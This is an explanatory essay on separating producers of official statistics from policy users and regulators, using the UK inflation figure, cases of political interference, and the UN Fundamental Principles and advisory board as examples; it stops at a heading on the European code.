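# Separating Statistics Producers from Regulators and Policy Users in Official Statistics

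## What are official statistics, and who makes, checks and uses them?

Official statistics are figures that government offices and other public bodies publish as a record of a country's economy, population, society and environment. They include the inflation rate, the unemployment rate, the census count and the level of public debt. Ministries and central banks act on these figures, and voters, businesses and journalists use many of them to judge how a government has done. According to the United Nations Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2014, official statistics serve the government, the economy and the public.

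A statistic is official because of who produces it. In the United Kingdom, the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* (2007) defines official statistics as those produced by a government department, a devolved administration (the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland) or anyone else acting for the Crown, and it lets ministers add others by order. The definition does not concern quality, which the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) assesses separately when it reviews statistics for accreditation. OSR's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) reserves the label "accredited official statistics" for those that meet its standards. The Retail Prices Index, an older measure of inflation, does not meet them, but the Office for National Statistics (2026) still publishes it because so many contracts refer to it.

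### How one inflation figure comes about

On 18 November 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's national statistical office, reported that consumer prices had risen by 3.6% in the 12 months to October. This figure is the annual change in the Consumer Prices Index (CPI), and a fairly long chain of people made decisions that affected it.

Some of those decisions were made decades ago by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which worked out the rules behind the CPI with the statistical offices of the member states. The UK has since left the EU, but ONS still follows the rules as far as it can so that British inflation stays comparable with inflation elsewhere. Two advisory panels, one technical and one of stakeholders, have guided its work on consumer prices since 2015. The EU rules settle large questions, such as whether to count the cost of living in a home one owns as a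 consumer price. The CPI leaves that cost out, while a related index, the CPIH, includes it along with Council Tax. CPIH inflation was 3.7% in October.

Rules never cover every case, though. The Office for National Statistics describes two cuts in electricity bills in its guide to the scope of the index. In 1996 the regional electricity companies in England and Wales took about £50 off each household's first bill, a one-off result of the National Grid's flotation. The statisticians treated the money as extra income for households, so it did not lower the price index. When bills fell again because a levy was abolished, they treated the reduction as a fall in prices. One decision was based on international guidelines and the other on how customers received the money, and both affected measured inflation.

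ONS also chooses the "basket" of items it prices to represent everything households buy, and reviews it every year. In 2026 it added 27 items, including houmous, pet grooming and dashboard cameras, and removed 19, which left 760 in the CPIH version (Office for National Statistics, 2026). To choose items, ONS uses spending surveys, market research, trade journals and reports from price collectors. It cannot select them at random because no complete list exists of the goods and services households buy, and it describes the selection as "a matter of judgement".

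To collect the prices, ONS selects 141 shopping locations at random, giving busier places a better chance. According to an ONS contract notice, around 300 field collectors visit them every month, and a commercial provider runs the operation. Collectors have some discretion over which products to price. For women's jeans, for example, they ask the shop which brands sell best, pick one product that fits the description and price it each month. ONS staff gather prices centrally for chains that charge the same everywhere and for items such as electricity. The local collection yields about 150,000 prices a month, most of them from a single Tuesday near the middle of the month. For the October figure, that day was 13 October or close to it. ONS does not announce collection dates in advance because of the "hypothetical risk" that a retailer might change its prices to influence the index.

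Since the February 2026 index, ONS has taken price data for about half the grocery market directly from supermarket tills and online sales. This provides about 300 million price points a month, replacing 25,000 prices that collectors used to write down in shops. When ONS recalculated the February CPI rate using the old method, it got 3.1% instead of the official 3.0%.

ONS compares each price with the price of the same product in January, combines these comparisons within narrow categories such as rice, and then combines the narrow categories into broader ones (cereals, food, food and non-alcoholic drinks) until a single index remains. At the upper levels, the combined index is a weighted average, the sum of *w* × *I* over all the categories, where *w* is a category's share of household spending and *I* is its price index. The weights for 2026 come from national accounts data on what households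 spent in 2024. ONS links each year's basket to the next to produce a continuous series, with the average for 2015 set at 100. The CPI rose from 139.8 in October 2025 to 144.9 in October 2026, an increase of 3.6% (144.9 ÷ 139.8 = 1.036).

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) published that result five weeks after the collection day. It sets release dates in advance. The CPI page it published at 7:00am on 19 November 2025 listed the next release for 17 December (Office for National Statistics, 2025).

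Other people make the decisions from this point. The government has set the Bank of England a target of 2% for CPI inflation, and the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to meet it. *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that on 5 November 2026 the committee voted 8–1 to raise its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point to 4%. The latest published inflation figure at that meeting was September's, 3.5%, because ONS did not release October's until thirteen days later.

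September's figure also affects benefits, which the government raises each spring to keep up with the cost of living ("uprating"). In *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates*, the Work and Pensions Secretary, McFadden (2026), announced on 28 October that most of the benefits in his review would rise by 3.5% from April 2027, in line with the CPI for the year to September. Using October's figure would have made the rise 3.6%. Parliament and ministers decide which statistic, if any, applies to each payment, and some payments don't follow the CPI. The basic and new state pensions rise by the highest of price growth, earnings growth or 2.5%, which this time was earnings growth, at 3.9%. A separate Act of Parliament gives the standard allowance of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, a rise above inflation. Housing allowances remain frozen.

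Governments also legitimately affect the inflation figure through policies that change prices. The Treasury cut its tax on electricity from 5% to zero on 1 October 2026, which contributed to a 0.8% fall in electricity prices that month. Gas prices rose by 6.3%, partly because Ofgem, the energy regulator, had raised its cap on household bills. These were changes in what people paid, and ONS recorded them. A minister who persuaded ONS to drop electricity from the basket would instead be changing how inflation is measured.

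### Producer, policy user and statistics regulator

ONS was the producer of the October figure. A producer designs, collects, compiles and publishes a statistic. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Producers of official statistics* also covers outside bodies that do statistical work on a producer's behalf, and the price collectors' employer likewise belongs on the producer's side. Statisticians in this role need professional independence to resist pressure. The EU's legal definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Professional independence* reproduces, covers choosing techniques, definitions and sources, and deciding the timing and content of releases, without pressure from political groups, interest groups or public authorities.

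The Bank of England and the Department for Work and Pensions were policy users. A policy user acts on a statistic or is judged by it, and often both. The Bank changes interest rates in response to the CPI, and the same index shows whether the Bank has hit its target. Policy users have a legitimate interest in how producers work, and sometimes a formal say in it. For instance, the 2007 Act required a response from the Bank before ONS could put supermarket data into the Retail Prices Index.

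OSR regulates statistics by setting standards for producers and checking whether they meet them. It doesn't collect prices or calculate the index, so it had no direct part in producing the October figure. It reviewed the consumer price statistics in July 2017, and they still have its accreditation. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Official statistics* explains that OSR can suspend or cancel an accreditation after serious breaches of its code, and that it then issues a notice of what the producer must put right. OSR also comments in public on how politicians and others use statistics.

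One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, publishes statistics on immigration. It is both the producer of those figures and the policy user whose record they describe.

### Two meanings of "regulator"

The word "regulator" causes much confusion in this subject. It ordinarily means a body that supervises an industry or service, but in relation to statistics such bodies are policy users. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms, the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals and care homes, and Ofgem caps energy bills. All of them need statistics to do their work, and published figures may reflect well or badly on them.

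The European Statistics Code of Practice sets standards for statistical offices across Europe. Its first principle, as quoted in a training webinar by the International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2026), calls for independence from "other policy, regulatory or administrative departments and bodies" and from private companies. A statistical office that follows it should not let a banking supervisor, for example, choose how to count bad loans. The principle is concerned with regulators of industries such as banking, so it does not rule out a body like the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which regulates statistics.

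An organisation that regulates an industry can also have its own statistics regulated. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR)'s *Annex* lists public bodies outside the ministries that can produce official statistics, including the Financial Conduct Authority, the Care Quality Commission and the Gambling Commission. When the Gambling Commission publishes official statistics on gambling, it is acting as a producer, and OSR regulates those statistics.

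### Centralised and decentralised systems

Countries differ in which bodies produce their official statistics. In a centralised system, one national statistical office produces most of them, as Statistics Canada does. In a decentralised system, ministries and agencies produce statistics on their own fields, usually alongside a national office that covers the economy and the population. The United States has a decentralised system, and its Bureau of Labor Statistics is part of the Department of Labor.

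The UK's system is also decentralised. *Inspiring Statistics*, a 2011 conference paper, reported that more than 150 departments, devolved administrations and other public bodies produced official statistics, on over 1,700 topics. ONS is the largest of these producers. In some of the others, statisticians work alongside the officials whose policies their figures measure, under the same minister.

### Two separations

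A statistics producer can be separated to different degrees from the policy users of its figures, the ministers and officials who might prefer a different number, and from the statistics regulator that judges its work. Within one country, the producer can be much more separate from one than from the other.

Two functions can be separated structurally or operationally. Structural separation puts them in different legal bodies, each with its own head, budget and line of accountability. Operational separation keeps them apart inside one legal body through internal rules, budgets and reporting lines. The UK uses both. ONS is structurally separate from policy users but only operationally separate from the statistics regulator, while the reverse is true of the Home Office's statisticians.

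| Producer | Distance from policy users | Distance from the statistics regulator |
|---|---|---|
| ONS | Structural: it belongs to the UK Statistics Authority (UKSA), outside the ministries | Operational: OSR is the other arm of UKSA |
| Home Office statisticians | Operational: they work inside the ministry, under rules that protect their decisions | Structural: OSR belongs to a different legal body |

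UKSA is a government department without a minister at its head. TSO's *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* (2007), the official publisher's summary of the law, says that it works at arm's length from ministers and that most of its board members are non-executive. Some ties to government remain, as the King appoints the National Statistician, the UK's chief statistician, on the Prime Minister's advice. Within UKSA, the separation between ONS and OSR depends on arrangements such as the head of OSR reporting directly to the chair of the board, as described in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR launches a refreshed Code of Practice for Statistics*.

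The Home Office has to separate statistics producers from policy users within a single ministry. Its release rules give its senior statistician "sole authority" over the content and timing of its statistical releases. The statistician may consult the National Statistician, but the minister does not make the decision.

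## Why separate the people who make a number from those judged by it?

The Home Office's release rules exist because a ministry that publishes figures on its own record has a conflict of interest. Georgiou (2017), in *The production of official statistics needs to be a separate branch of government*, argued that no branch of government should produce the statistics others use to assess its performance. Georgiou, who headed Greece's statistical office from 2010 to 2015, wants official statistics to be separate from ministers, as the courts are. Few countries have this degree of separation. Prévost (2019), in *Measuring the formal and informal independence of National Statistical Offices*, compared the laws of 35 mostly rich countries and noted that statistical offices normally sit within the executive.

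The same reasoning supports milder forms of separation. A policy user gains from a flattering figure. The producer has to use judgment to compile the figure, and outsiders cannot easily check that judgment. If the user controls the producer, the figure will be biased, or people will suspect that it is.

### The premises

Decent evidence supports the first premise. *Many shades of wrong* (Aragão and Linsi, 2022) reviews studies that searched published economic figures for signs of political bias. Most of the biases were modest, but they tended to be larger when an outside body had set a hard target, when an election was near, or when the country was in financial trouble. Some studies found that developing countries' reported incomes cluster around the World Bank thresholds that decide who gets aid, so a government may sometimes prefer to look poor.

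Politicians also have a reason not to interfere with statistics. Howard points out in *Government Statistical Agencies and the Politics of Credibility* that they damage their own standing if voters catch them interfering, so some may publicly make a point of not doing so. This restrains them less when a number has financial value even if nobody believes it. In 1995 Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, threatened to end all funding for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) unless it "fixed" the consumer price index. Social Security payments rise with that index, so a lower figure would have saved the government money.

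ONS's two treatments of cheaper electricity show how much a statistic can depend on its producer's discretion. Aragão and Linsi report a more extreme case, in which two researchers' estimates of the value of foreign investors' stakes in unlisted Danish companies ranged from 22% to 156% of GDP, depending on which method from the International Monetary Fund's manual they used.

Outsiders can check such choices only up to a point, because producers must keep individual answers confidential and few users have the time or training to rework an index. *Risk management in the use of published statistical results for policy decisions* (2023) describes the same difficulty, though it deals with policy researchers rather than statistical offices. The person using an estimate has trouble working out what its author was trying to achieve by reporting it. Comparing official figures with independent estimates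 makes large distortions easier to spot, but nobody would notice a quarter of a point that way. Briviba, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Governments manipulate official Statistics*, cite Turkey, where independent researchers put inflation at 160% when the official rate was 79%, and seven in ten Turks believed the researchers.

People can also lose faith in sound figures. On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of BLS, Erika McEntarfer, and called that day's weak employment figures "rigged", though his administration has never produced evidence of manipulation. Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, found that a newspaper-based index of uncertainty about economic policy rose sharply from the week before the dismissal to the week after. They estimate that a rise of that size implies about $20 billion in lost output; BLS's annual budget was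 $704 million. I would be cautious about the exact size of the loss, because some of the rise may have come from the employment report itself, which contained bad news and large downward revisions.

In *Extracting Statistical Offices from Policy Making Bodies to Buttress Official Statistical Production*, Georgiou calls this second danger "political attack risk", the chance that a politician accuses statisticians of having given in to pressure. He distinguishes it from "pressure risk", the chance that someone pressures them or that they censor themselves. An office inside a ministry is more exposed to both. The accusation is easy to make, and the office's place in the hierarchy makes it plausible.

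### What the power to distort costs an honest government

A little arithmetic shows why a government with nothing to hide might still want to give up control. Suppose that people think inflation is low with probability *p* before they see any figure. The statistical office always reports "low" when inflation is low. When inflation is high, an office under the government's control reports "low" anyway with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that inflation really is low, given a report of "low", is

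*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

With *p* = 0.5, this gives:

| Chance of a false "low" (*q*) | How often the office reports "low" | Belief after a "low" report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 |

In the bottom row, the report is worthless because it doesn't change what people believe. In the middle row, an honest government has brought inflation down and its office has truthfully reported this, but the public can't tell it apart from a government that would have lied. People therefore think there is only a two-in-three chance that the good news is true. Their belief depends on the *q* they assume, whatever the office actually does.

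Control over the figure also doesn't benefit a government on average. A government that can distort the figure gets more "low" reports, but people believe each one less, and the product of the second and third columns is 0.5 in every row. The government gains credibility in bad years only by losing it in good years.

Economists have found a similar problem in markets. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) modelled a seller who knows the quality of the goods and can tamper with the messages buyers receive, as long as the overall mix of messages stays the same. This seller cannot credibly tell buyers anything useful, whereas one who could commit to a disclosure policy would reveal everything and make more money. The parallel with government is loose. In the model, a seller who wants the same reaction whatever the quality gains nothing from reshuffling messages, and a government that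 always wants to report low inflation is rather like that seller. But nobody knows in advance how often inflation ought to be low, so a government can add false reports instead of swapping them around.

The calculation also assumes that people know roughly what *q* is. A government can gain from distortion for as long as they underestimate it. If a contract refers to the published number, as Argentina's inflation-linked debt did, that number applies whether or not people believe it.

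### Choosing the lowest of three honest estimates

Published statistics can be distorted even when every figure comes from a defensible method, correctly applied. Suppose inflation is 3.0% and statisticians have three equally defensible ways to estimate it. Each is right on average, with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points. If someone looks at all three results and publishes the lowest, the expected error is −0.846 standard deviations, or about −0.25 points, so published inflation will average about 2.75%.

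The size of the bias depends on the assumptions. With two methods to choose from, it is about −0.17 points. Real methods often use the same price data, so their errors move together, and a correlation of 0.75 between those errors halves the three-method bias to about −0.13. The bias disappears if the statisticians commit to one method before seeing the results, which is a good reason to publish methods in advance.

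Aragão and Linsi call this "the opportunistic use of methodology space", one of four types of manipulation they describe. In the crudest, politicians make statisticians publish a number that everyone involved knows to be wrong. In another, nobody knows the right number and politicians encourage a convenient guess. Governments can also leave the statisticians alone and rearrange the payments or other transactions that the statistic records. Aragão and Linsi studied scandals in Argentina, Brazil and Greece and found the crudest type to be rare. They chose cases in which governments had been caught, so the subtler types may be even more common elsewhere.

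### The channels of influence

A policy user can influence a producer through appointments and dismissals, the budget, methods, what data is collected, the timing of releases, early access, and suppression.

A minister who can replace the chief statistician may be able to influence the statistics without ever giving an instruction. Georgiou thinks this makes self-censorship a serious danger, because statisticians guess what their superiors would like and adjust their work before anyone asks. Prévost's scale of independence awards points for laws that require an open competition for the post, set qualifications, fix the term of office and state the grounds for dismissal. In the United States, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto as McEntarfer's successor by 51 votes to 47, as Mutikani (2026) reported in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. Matsumoto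 had worked at BLS since 2015, though he was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump chose him. His background may reassure users, but knowing how McEntarfer lost the job may also make him more likely to censor himself.

Gingrich's threat was blunt, but yearly funding also gives politicians regular opportunities to apply quieter pressure through the budget. *How to fund official statistics production to support statistical principles and ethics* argues that this risk grows as the gap between the funding decision and the statistical work gets shorter. Cuts can do damage whatever the motive. Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reported that BLS and the US Census Bureau had lost expertise they could not replace quickly. Moving an office can have the same effect. Citro, Auerbach and colleagues (2022), in *What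 Protects the Autonomy of the Federal Statistical Agencies?*, report that the Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service lost two thirds of its staff after a rushed move to Kansas City.

Influence over methods works as in the example of the three estimates, and some laws allow it. Under Canada's 2017 Statistics Act, for example, ministers share authority over methodology, an arrangement for which Prévost gives no points.

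A government can also avoid an awkward figure by not collecting the data. In September 2020 the US Department of Agriculture abruptly suspended a survey that the Department of Labor used to set minimum wages for farm workers, but later reinstated it. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* accuses the Trump administration of undermining the government's ability to measure the effects of its cuts to food assistance and health coverage. The think tank opposes those cuts. Its charge is hard to prove or disprove because a government may cancel the same survey either to save money or to hide something.

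The timing of a statistical release matters most when it could move markets. Georgiou describes a ministry that, just before selling government bonds, tells the statistical office inside it to publish a release early or delay it, depending on how investors are likely to react. He writes that this has happened at least once, but does not name the country.

Pre-release access gives ministers time to prepare their own account of a figure, to talk about it before anyone else can, or to ask the statisticians to recheck it. It is worse if officials have to "clear" the number. In another of Georgiou's examples, a ministry's statisticians send a correct figure to their superiors for clearance, and the superiors change it before it reaches the national statistical office.

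Suppression can mean cancelling a release or removing part of it. According to Citro and colleagues, political appointees in the Justice Department under George W. Bush tried to alter a Bureau of Justice Statistics press release. Many people read only the press release, so an official can hide a finding from them without changing the data.

Howard interviewed statisticians in Australia, Canada, Sweden, the UK and the United States, and concluded that official statistics in liberal democracies are consistently insulated from direct political interference. But his interviewees had reputations to protect, and he spoke to them before the events of 2025. The insulation may also depend more on custom than on law. Citro and colleagues, several of whom had run US statistical agencies, found that only four of the 13 main US agencies had their own legal protections.

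Structural separation makes most of these channels harder to use, but it cannot stop a government from rearranging its own transactions. Aragão and Linsi expect this kind of manipulation to be most likely where statisticians are capable and independent, because the other channels are closed.

### What separation can cost

Statisticians who work beside policy officials hear early which decisions are coming and what information would help. Georgiou argues that an independent office can learn the same things through user committees and regular consultations, and that it should publish a record of them. This seems adequate for established statistics such as the CPI, but less so in an emergency. Citro and colleagues credit several US agencies, all inside government departments, with responding quickly to the need for data on the effects of COVID-19.

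Another common argument for keeping statisticians inside a ministry is that it gives them access to administrative data, the records that ministries keep on taxes, benefits or visas. Working inside a ministry helps statisticians understand its records, but it doesn't guarantee access to them. Before 2010, Greece's statistical service was a unit of the finance ministry but had no power to demand crucial data from it. In the United States, combining tax and census data requires one cabinet secretary to ask another, and Citro and colleagues say that this procedure has delayed important projects by years. Georgiou would give statisticians a legal right of access. His argument is stronger on this point, at least where ministries obey the law promptly.

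Democratic accountability is a harder problem. Habermann and Louis (2020), in *Can the fundamental principles of official statistics and the political process co-exist?*, argue that a statistical office cannot be fully independent because its legal authority and its money come from the political process. They consider some oversight desirable as well as inevitable, since taxpayers fund the office. Georgiou's separate branch would publish audited accounts and report to both the government and the legislature, and an independent committee would select its head. This would put politicians further from the figures, but they would still have some influence because somebody would have to appoint the committee and vote the budget.

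### Who decides what to measure?

Technical rules can't settle whether a country should spend its money on counting farm wages or honey bees. The usual solution is for users to decide what data they need and statisticians to choose the methods. A finance minister may ask for quarterly figures on rents, but may not choose the sample or the formula. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2017) takes this view for the United States. It recommends that agencies seek outside advice on what policy requires, and objects only to influence meant to undermine an agency's impartiality or professional judgement. Similarly, in Prévost's scoring, an office that shares control of its programme with the government gets half the points, because outside input can make the data more relevant, but one that shares control of its methods gets none.

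The division is sensible, but a user can present a choice of method as a need. In March 2018 the US Commerce Secretary decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The stated need was for data on citizens in each census block, the smallest area the Census Bureau uses, to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The bureau's staff believed they could meet this need better and more cheaply by linking records they already held, and feared the question would discourage minority households from responding. They proposed a technical meeting with the Department of Justice, which had asked for the data, but the department cancelled it.

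The Secretary objected that modelled estimates were not a complete count and might not be accurate enough. Users should partly decide how accurate a figure must be, because they know what it is for. But the Department of Justice never specified the accuracy it required, so the statisticians could not show that their method was accurate enough. This account comes from Habermann and Louis, who both helped the challengers in court. The Supreme Court ruled against the government by 5 votes to 4 because the explanation did not match the decision. It did not rule that statisticians should choose the method, and the four dissenting judges thought Congress had left that choice to the Secretary.

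Canada's government also blurred the line between political and methodological decisions in 2010, when it moved most census questions to a voluntary survey. It said it was responding to complaints about intrusive questions, and politicians can properly decide how much to demand of citizens. But making a survey voluntary also affects its method, because it changes who answers. Budget cuts can affect method too, since a legislature that cuts a survey's funding may force a smaller sample without having discussed sample size.

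A government can cause trouble even when it only tells a statistics office what information it needs. In 2017 Australia's parliament refused to fund a public vote on same-sex marriage, so the government had the Australian Bureau of Statistics run a one-question national survey instead. According to Howard, some of the bureau's staff saw this as a violation of its independence, although the government chose only the question and did not dictate the result.

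### The comparison with central banks

Many governments have given up direct control of interest rates for reasons similar to the argument about *q*. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that can choose its policy anew each period can end up with higher inflation and no less unemployment, because people expect it to allow more inflation to try to reduce unemployment. An independent central bank is one way to make a promise of low inflation believable. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear difference in growth or unemployment.

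The division of labour is similar too. The UK government sets the Bank of England's target but not its interest rates, much as users might decide what statistics they need but not how to produce them. Prévost adapted his scale from one that economists had built for central banks. But "independence" can mean very different things in practice. Kay (2007) wrote in *Independence for National Statistics* that the Bank had been given broadly what the word implies, while the "independence" offered to ONS meant broadly the opposite.

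The case for independence is in one respect stronger for statisticians than for central bankers. A central bank's policy decisions cost borrowers or savers money, so giving those decisions to unelected officials takes power away from voters. A statistical office does not make policy, and voters need its figures to judge the people who do.

The evidence is weaker, however. Briviba and colleagues compared official GDP in 195 countries with the GDP predicted from satellite images of night-time lights, and found no link between a statistical office's independence and the gap between the two. They had expected independence to reduce manipulation, partly by analogy with central banks. They warn against reading their results as causal, and night-time lights are too crude a measure to detect a bias of a quarter of a point.

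Central banks also have a measure of performance that statistical offices lack. The CPI shows whether the Bank of England has hit its inflation target, but there is no second figure for checking whether ONS has measured inflation correctly.

### Why an independent producer needs a regulator

A statistics producer that is independent of ministers still has interests of its own. Howard suggests that statisticians gain authority by appearing competent, and may lose it if others come to think they make frequent and serious mistakes. He adds that they may benefit from making their work look too difficult for outsiders to follow. A chief statistician who finds an old error therefore has reasons to correct it quietly or to put off looking for others. The failure of the UK's labour market survey shows that figures can go badly wrong without ministerial interference.

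The first argument, about bodies that look good when a figure is favourable, also applies to the producer of the statistics. The producer gains from looking reliable, it has discretion, and outsiders cannot easily check its work. A statistics regulator can help because it has the expertise and access that ordinary users lack, and its own reputation does not depend on the figures being right.

Company accounts are the closest comparison. Managers prepare the accounts that shareholders use to judge them, and the law allows this if an outside auditor examines the accounts. By the same reasoning, a ministry could keep producing statistics about its own work if a strong regulator checked them, which is roughly the Home Office's position. The comparison therefore supports having a separate regulator but weakens the case for taking producers out of ministries.

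Georgiou argues that monitoring bodies can achieve little if the statisticians they monitor serve political interests. The example of the three estimates supports his argument. A regulator that examined the published method would find nothing wrong with it, and would detect the bias only if it knew that someone had seen the other two results first. Statistics regulators also check less often than auditors, who examine a company's accounts every year. OSR's review of the UK's consumer price statistics dates from 2017.

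DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. Separating a statistics regulator from the producer can make discovery less likely but reporting more likely. A regulator in the same organisation as the producer may hear of problems sooner and understand them better, yet find it more awkward to announce them. A regulator in a separate body has less to lose by speaking out, but it may have to rely on what the producer chooses to disclose, and it will compete with the producer for a small pool of experts.

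It also matters who chooses and pays the checker. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the firms that audited their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show which mattered most, but they suggest that a producer should not choose or pay its own regulator. Giving those powers to a minister would bring back the original problem, because the minister could use the regulator to put pressure on the producer.

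## What do the UN principles and the European code require?

The UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics apply worldwide, and the European Statistics Code of Practice applies to the EU and the four EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). The UK has its own code. The UN principles and the European code are both meant to protect statistics producers from policy users. Neither requires a country to set up a separate statistics regulator, so a government can comply with both and still leave its statistical office to check its own work.

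### Why the end of central planning prompted the UN principles

In a centrally planned economy, the government set production targets and the statistical office collected reports from factories and farms on how far they had met those targets. The office worked for the planners, who were by far its most important users. When the countries of Eastern Europe began moving to market economies at the end of the 1980s, voters, businesses and foreign lenders needed figures too, but they had little reason to trust an office that was used to taking instructions.

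Eastern statisticians already knew their Western colleagues well. According to a UN account, the two groups met regularly in Geneva throughout the Cold War as members of the Conference of European Statisticians, a UN body, to exchange data and agree on common standards. In 1990 the Conference considered the role of official statisticians in a democracy and decided to draw up a set of principles.

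According to a record of a 2022 meeting by the International Association for Official Statistics (IAOS), Poland led the working group, which included Bulgaria, France, Romania, Spain, Switzerland and Turkey and met three times in 1990 and 1991. The group drew on codes of ethics that statisticians had written for themselves in the 1980s, and the principles still read rather like a code of ethics. They describe how a good statistical office behaves and contain little about what a minister may not do. The UN Economic Commission for Europe approved them at ministerial level in 1992.

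The UN then consulted countries in other regions. The UN Secretary-General's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (1993) summarises the 61 replies, all but two of which supported the principles in general. One country thought the phrase "democratic society" was biased and wanted to add "and/or socialist society". Another wanted the first principle to require publication "without political intervention". Neither addition is in the final text. A third country admitted that conditions at home would make the principles hard to introduce soon. This support is weak evidence of commitment, because a government could agree to the principles without changing anything it did.

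The UN Statistical Commission, where countries' chief statisticians agree on international standards, adopted the principles in April 1994 with a new preamble. The General Assembly endorsed them in January 2014, which gave them support beyond the statistical profession. Ministries have been slower to adopt them. At the 2022 meeting Ola Awad, the head of the Palestinian Bureau of Statistics, said policymakers might have taken note of the principles but did not seem to have committed to them. Habermann, who later helped challenge the citizenship question in the US census, recalled that the United States favoured the principles at first but did not consider them critical to the integrity of its own statistics. He thought recent politics had shown that they were.

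### The UN principles that bear on separation

Five of the ten UN principles are relevant to separating statistics producers from regulators and policy users. The other five cover explaining methods, choosing data sources, coordination within a country, international standards and cooperation between countries.

Principle 1 in the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) requires agencies to compile official statistics and make them available "on an impartial basis", because citizens have a right to public information. It also requires the statistics to be of practical use, which gives users a legitimate say in what an office measures. The United Nations Statistics Division's short title for this principle includes "Equal Access", but the principle has no rule about who may see a figure first. A minister who reads the inflation rate a day early therefore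 arguably doesn't breach its wording, even though this goes against its spirit.

Principle 2 requires agencies to decide "according to strictly professional considerations" how to collect, process, store and present data, in order to keep the public's trust. This forbids a statistician to publish the lowest of the three honest estimates of inflation because it is the lowest. The principle doesn't mention the timing of releases, so it offers less help against a ministry that delays a bad figure until it has sold its bonds. The word "independence" appears in none of the ten principles, though the preamble calls the professional independence and accountability of statistical agencies "crucial".

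UN Principle 4 allows agencies to comment when someone misinterprets or misuses statistics, but does not require them to. A chief statistician can cite it when correcting a minister who misquotes the unemployment rate, but would not breach it by staying silent.

UN Principle 6 separates statistics from the rest of government by requiring statistical agencies to keep data about identifiable people and companies strictly confidential and use it only for statistics. A tax inspector therefore cannot look up what a shop told the price collectors, and an immigration officer cannot search census forms. This also helps the agencies, since people are more likely to answer honestly if they believe their answers won't be shared. A statistical unit inside a ministry may find it harder to convince them of this, even if it follows the same rule.

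Principle 7 requires countries to publish the laws, regulations and measures under which their statistical systems operate, so outsiders can see which powers ministers have kept. Canada's 2017 law, which gives ministers some of the authority over methods, is hard to reconcile with Principle 2. Prévost could give Canada a lower mark for it because the law is public.

The UN principles do not specify who appoints the chief statistician, on what grounds a government may dismiss one, or who sets the statistical office's budget. A country could follow all ten with its statistical office inside the finance ministry, provided that the minister did not interfere with the methods. The principles also do not require a regulator. Their preamble states that legal and institutional frameworks must guarantee the principles, but it leaves the design of those frameworks to each country.

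Gero Carletto of the World Bank told the 2022 meeting that the UN principles are not legally binding and that compliance is voluntary. He suggested documenting good and bad examples more systematically to give countries more reason to comply. Other participants wanted an international convention on data, with incentives for following the principles and disincentives for not following them.

### The UN's advisory board

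The Statistical Commission had relied on expert groups to promote the principles and track how countries applied them. In 2023 it endorsed the idea of an independent advisory board to deal with countries that failed to comply. The UN Secretary-General's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2023) contained draft terms for the board, which would have received reports of possible breaches, looked into them and, in severe cases, proposed corrective action to national authorities. Its members would have included former chief statisticians and experts in law and ethics. It would also have published an annual report, with replies from statistical offices that chose to respond to its findings.

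Even the "Independent Advisory Board" could not have ordered a government to do anything, but it could have embarrassed one. The Commission asked for more consultation. In the UN Secretary-General's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2024), the board had become the "Consultative Advisory Board".

Some countries still had objections when the Commission met in March 2025. The United Nations' *(3rd Meeting) 56th Statistical Commission* (2025), a transcript of the debate, shows that India was uneasy about the board "addressing instances of non-adherence", especially at the request of "other key stakeholders", which the terms did not define. Uganda wanted to leave enforcement to national and regional laws. The Philippines, which kept calling the board independent, hoped it would stand "beyond political considerations". China and the EU supported the revised terms.

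India's objection matters because a chief statistician under pressure from a minister may be unable to ask the UN for help, since they could lose their job for asking. A professional association could ask instead, but only if the board accepted requests from outsiders.

The UN Statistical Commission's *Report on the fifty-sixth session* (2025) records that the Commission replaced the words about non-adherence with "providing guidance to strengthen adherence" and stressed that the board was advisory and would respect each country's own arrangements. Another change was that five of the board's members would now come from the Commission and serve for as long as they sit on it. Poland, speaking for the EU, welcomed the recent experience they would bring. But people who currently represent their governments may be less willing than retired statisticians to criticise another government.

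A year later, the UN Statistical Commission endorsed the list of members, according to its *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026). The UN therefore has a standing body for the principles for the first time. An advisory board may be useful to a country that wants to improve its statistical law, since a government is more likely to invite an adviser than an investigator, but it offers much less to statisticians whose own government interferes with their work.

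### Principle 1 of the European code

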